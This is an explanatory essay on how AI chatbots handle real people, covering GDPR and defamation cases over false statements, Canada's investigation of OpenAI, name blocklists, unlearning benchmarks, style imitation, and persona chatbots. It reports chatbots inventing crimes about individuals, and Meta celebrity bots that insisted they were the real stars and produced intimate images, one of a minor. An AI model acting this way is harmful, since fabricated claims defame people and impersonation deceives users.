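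Defamation law generally requires someone other than the victim to receive the false statement. Holmen had asked the question himself, though he feared that the story might spread. The GDPR has no such requirement. It obliges organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors, so noyb could object to the answer itself. Noyb asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the answer and fine-tune the model, and suggested that it also fine the company.

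Defamation claims in the United States have had mixed results. In May 2025 a Georgia court rejected a claim by the radio host Mark Walters, whom ChatGPT had falsely described as accused of embezzlement. The journalist who received the answer hadn't believed it, and OpenAI had warned users about errors. *Robby Starbuck files defamation lawsuit against Meta* (Parvini, 2025) reports that Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued after Meta's chatbot falsely linked him to the Capitol riot. Starbuck said he had told the company about the errors, which makes them harder to call accidents. Meta settled in August 2025, so no court decided the point.

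It is unclear how strictly European authorities will apply the accuracy rule. In late November 2026, noyb listed Holmen's complaint as pending, with the Irish regulator now leading the case. noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024) describes an earlier complaint about a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT kept getting wrong. There appears to be no published decision on that complaint. Italy fined OpenAI €15 million over ChatGPT's launch, but a Rome court annulled the fine in March 2026. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the fine as the only final European decision about that period. According to PPC Land, the court did not rule on the alleged violations.

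The accuracy rule, read literally, could stop chatbots from discussing people at all, since no developer can guarantee that every generated sentence is true. Canadian federal law has a more workable standard, under which information must be as accurate as its purpose requires. For example, a summary of a job applicant would need to be more accurate than a wedding speech.

Four Canadian regulators investigated OpenAI and published their findings in May 2026. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) explains that OpenAI had never checked how accurate GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were about individuals. When it later tested other models on questions about people, without web access, their accuracy ranged from 15.5 to 70 per cent. A newer model, GPT-5 Thinking, had an error rate of 3.7 per cent in biographies, or 1 per cent with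 web access. The two tests aren't directly comparable, because the first deliberately used questions likely to produce errors. The biographies were also of notable people, so the low error rate is weak evidence of how accurately the model would answer a question about Holmen.

### Blocking a name

If someone shows that ChatGPT gives false information about them, OpenAI may try to correct the model by fine-tuning it. If that doesn't work, OpenAI adds the person's name or other verified details to a blocklist. One filter then checks users' prompts for those details and another checks the answers, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada.

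Names are a poor way to identify people. OpenAI acts on a request only when it can verify that the information belongs uniquely to the person asking, which someone with a common name may be unable to prove. If it blocks the name, it also blocks answers about everyone else with that name. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. ChatGPT had once falsely said he was jailed for bribery, when he had helped to expose it. Blocking his name suppressed the false story, but also the true one that did him credit.

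Removing a person's name can also leave a false story in place. Starbuck alleged that Meta had removed his name from its chatbot's answers but kept the original claims in its data, according to The Daily Signal.

In 2024, OpenAI said it could not block the public figure's wrong birthday without blocking everything else about him. It has since told the Canadian regulators that it can block a single detail about a public figure without blocking the rest. It can also prompt the model to search the web when a user asks about someone who has requested a correction. Searching is better than giving no answer if reliable pages about the person exist, but for most private people they don't.

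### Public figures and private people

Letting public figures remove themselves from language models would damage news, history and criticism. A voter may want to know how a politician voted or whether that politician was convicted of a crime. A model also needs accurate information about the politician to recognise false claims about them. These uses require facts about the politician but don't require the model to imitate anyone.

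OpenAI therefore refuses some deletion requests from public figures, especially about matters on which they have spoken publicly. It usually treats people as public figures if they have a significant online presence, such as a Wikipedia page. This test is crude, because a crime victim may have a page and a powerful local official may not. The Canadian regulators didn't have enough evidence to judge how well it works. They got OpenAI to agree to test having its models refuse to give the names or birth dates of public figures' children, even if a website had published them.

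Private people have a stronger claim to be left out, because a general model rarely needs to know anything about them. Someone with a good reason to look up a plumber or a new colleague can use a search engine. OpenAI told the regulators that it now masks names, telephone numbers and other personal details in web pages before training on them. Masking protects people who don't know the dataset exists, and it should make the model only slightly less useful.

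The regulators disagreed about whether such measures were enough. The federal commissioner considered the complaint conditionally resolved, but the regulators in Alberta and British Columbia found that OpenAI still lacked the consent their laws require for scraped data and could not obtain it.

Masking also wouldn't reliably prevent a story like the one about Holmen. A model that has learned nothing about a name can still generate a plausible biography for it. To protect private people from false statements, the developer also has to train the model to respond that it has no information about them.

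### Testing whether a language model has forgotten someone

OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that removing a person's information from a trained language model is not currently feasible. Each adjustment to the weights depends on all the earlier ones, and the company has no record of which text changed which weights. Researchers have developed approximate removal methods, but two benchmarks from 2024 show how hard it is to tell whether they work.

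For TOFU, Maini and colleagues invented 200 authors, so that no model could already know anything about them. They fine-tuned a model on 20 questions and answers about each author, then tried to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. They also fine-tuned a second model that never saw those authors, which gave them a standard for what real forgetting would look like. For each question $q$, they calculated

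$$R=\frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}P(\hat a_i\mid q)^{1/|\hat a_i|}}{P(\tilde a\mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

Here $\tilde a$ is a reworded correct answer, the $\hat a_i$ are $n$ similar but wrong answers, and $P$ is the probability the model gives each one. The exponents adjust for the answers' lengths. A low $R$ means the model still gives the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. The researchers counted the authors as forgotten if a statistical test found no significant difference between the two models' values of $R$.

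They also checked what the model could still answer about the remaining invented authors, real authors and the world in general. None of the simple methods they tried worked well, and stronger forgetting tended to damage the model's other knowledge. Passing the test is also weak evidence of forgetting when only two authors are removed, because 40 questions may be too few to reveal a difference. Real people should be harder to remove than invented ones, since a model may have learned about them from thousands of pages.

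RWKU, by Jin and colleagues, tests unlearning on 200 famous people about whom existing models already contain information. The unlearning method receives only the model and the person's name, which is realistic because a developer can't easily find every page that mentions someone. The researchers then try to recover the information with direct questions, sentences to complete, and trickier prompts that use role play or another language. They also test whether the model can still supply related facts. After unlearning Stephen King, for example, it should still be able to name who starred in *The Shining*.

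Models that seemed to have lost information about a person when asked directly often produced more of it when completing a sentence or responding to a trick prompt. Methods that removed more of this information also tended to remove more related facts, and trying to remove many people at once could ruin the model.

In work presented in 2025, two research teams recovered information that language models had supposedly forgotten. Hu and colleagues did so with a little further training on loosely related text. For instance, general encyclopaedia material about Harry Potter revived memorised passages from the novels. Zhang and colleagues did so by storing models' weights less precisely, as people routinely do to run them on cheaper hardware. When the unlearning method was designed to preserve a model's other abilities, the model retained on average 21 per cent of the supposedly forgotten knowledge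 before this change and 83 per cent after it. These experiments mainly concerned books and news rather than people, but they suggest that unlearning in text models, like concept erasure in image models, often hides information without removing it.

### Writing like someone else

Training greatly affects how well a model imitates a writer. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) compared AI imitations of award-winning authors with imitations by trained writers. Expert readers strongly preferred the human versions when the models worked only from prompts. After the researchers fine-tuned a model on an author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI versions for both their quality and their faithfulness to the author's style. The typical cost was $81 per author.

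Authors have a serious economic complaint when imitating them suddenly becomes this cheap, but that isn't a good reason to extend likeness rights to style. Copyright protects an author's text but not their style, partly because writers learn by imitating one another. A right in style would also be hard to limit, since many people write short sentences or dry jokes. And few readers could identify most people from their prose alone, the way friends can from a face or voice.

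Data protection law may still cover the text a model learns a person's writing style from. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that a candidate's written exam answers were personal data, partly because they reflect how the candidate thinks. A private person could therefore object to a developer's use of their forum posts even if they don't own their writing style.

The complaint becomes much stronger when someone attaches the author's name to the imitation. In 1998 the High Court in London ruled for Alan Clark, a politician known for his published diaries, against a newspaper that had printed spoof ones. The newspaper had named the real writer, but the judge found that many readers would still think Clark had written the column. The newspaper could continue to parody him if it made the authorship clear.

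### Chatbots that speak as real people

Grammarly, a writing tool, attached real names to AI-generated advice. Paying users of its Expert Review feature could submit text and get feedback "inspired" by well-known writers such as Stephen King and by more obscure academics. Some of these people were dead, and none appears to have given permission, according to Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities*.

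The journalist Julia Angwin learned from another journalist's reporting that Grammarly was using her name in a feature that offered "expert" feedback. On 11 March 2026 she filed a proposed class action in New York against Grammarly's owner, Superhuman, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grammarly Sued Over Feature Touting Unwitting ‘Expert’ Feedback* (2026). Superhuman withdrew the feature the same day. Gizmodo reports that the suit seeks to represent hundreds of writers and editors. There appears to be no ruling yet.

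Angwin's claim is simpler than the Suno musicians' claim about model weights because customers could see the names. Her claim also doesn't depend on copying, as Schneider (2026) points out in *Grammarly Suit Flags Right Of Publicity As Key AI Issue*. Angwin could make the same complaint even if Superhuman had licensed everything she ever wrote. According to FindLaw, she also fears that users will blame her for bad advice she never gave.

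Superhuman could reply that a writing teacher does not need Stephen King's permission to ask what he would cut from a paragraph. That is a good defence of a user who types the same question into a general chatbot, but it is less convincing for a company that chooses the names itself and sells the feature partly on those people's reputations.

Celebrity chatbots on Meta's platforms went further and often insisted that they were the people they imitated. In August 2025, Reuters found dozens of these flirtatious chatbots, which used the names and likenesses of Taylor Swift, Scarlett Johansson and other stars without permission. Users had made many of them, but a Meta employee had made at least three. The chatbots invited a test user to meet them. Some produced realistic intimate pictures of adult stars, and one generated a shirtless picture of a 16-year-old actor.

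Meta's rules prohibited direct impersonation, but a spokesman said celebrity characters were acceptable if labelled as parody. A label at the top of a chat is little use if the chatbot then insists it is the real person. According to KSL's *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission*, Lemley doubted that California's exception for transformed works would apply, because the chatbots simply used the stars' images. Meta deleted about a dozen of the chatbots shortly before the report came out. None of the celebrities appears to have sued over them.

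#### Personas built from a prompt

A persona like these may need no training on the person. Its maker can write a name and description, add a photograph and have a general model generate the replies. In October 2024, Drew Crecente found a chatbot on Character.AI that used the name and yearbook photograph of his daughter Jennifer, who was murdered in 2006. Character.AI removed it after he complained.

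Such a persona can also be accurate. Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed about 1,000 Americans for two hours each, with their consent, and put each transcript into a language model's prompt. Without being trained on any of the participants, the model predicted each person's answers to a social survey 85 per cent as accurately as the person matched their own answers two weeks later. Predicting survey answers is easier than fooling a friend, but the result shows how much a persona can draw from material supplied in the prompt.

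This is strong evidence that any protection against personas has to cover how models are used. A rule confined to training would not have helped Drew Crecente, and it wouldn't stop a former partner from giving a chatbot a private person's old messages and telling it to reply as that person.

Training still matters. A one-line prompt can produce a convincing imitation of Taylor Swift only because the model has already learned a great deal about her, and closely imitating an author's prose may require fine-tuning on their books. But the model also needs much of what it learned about Swift to discuss her music or check a rumour about her, so removing that information to prevent impersonation would make it worse at those tasks.

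A rule on use has to distinguish between personas too. A company that lets users publish chatbots can check each one's name and photograph before publishing it, and refuse any that poses as a real person without permission. Private chats are harder to judge, because the service may be unable to tell whether the former partner with the old messages wants to harass the private person or rehearse an apology.
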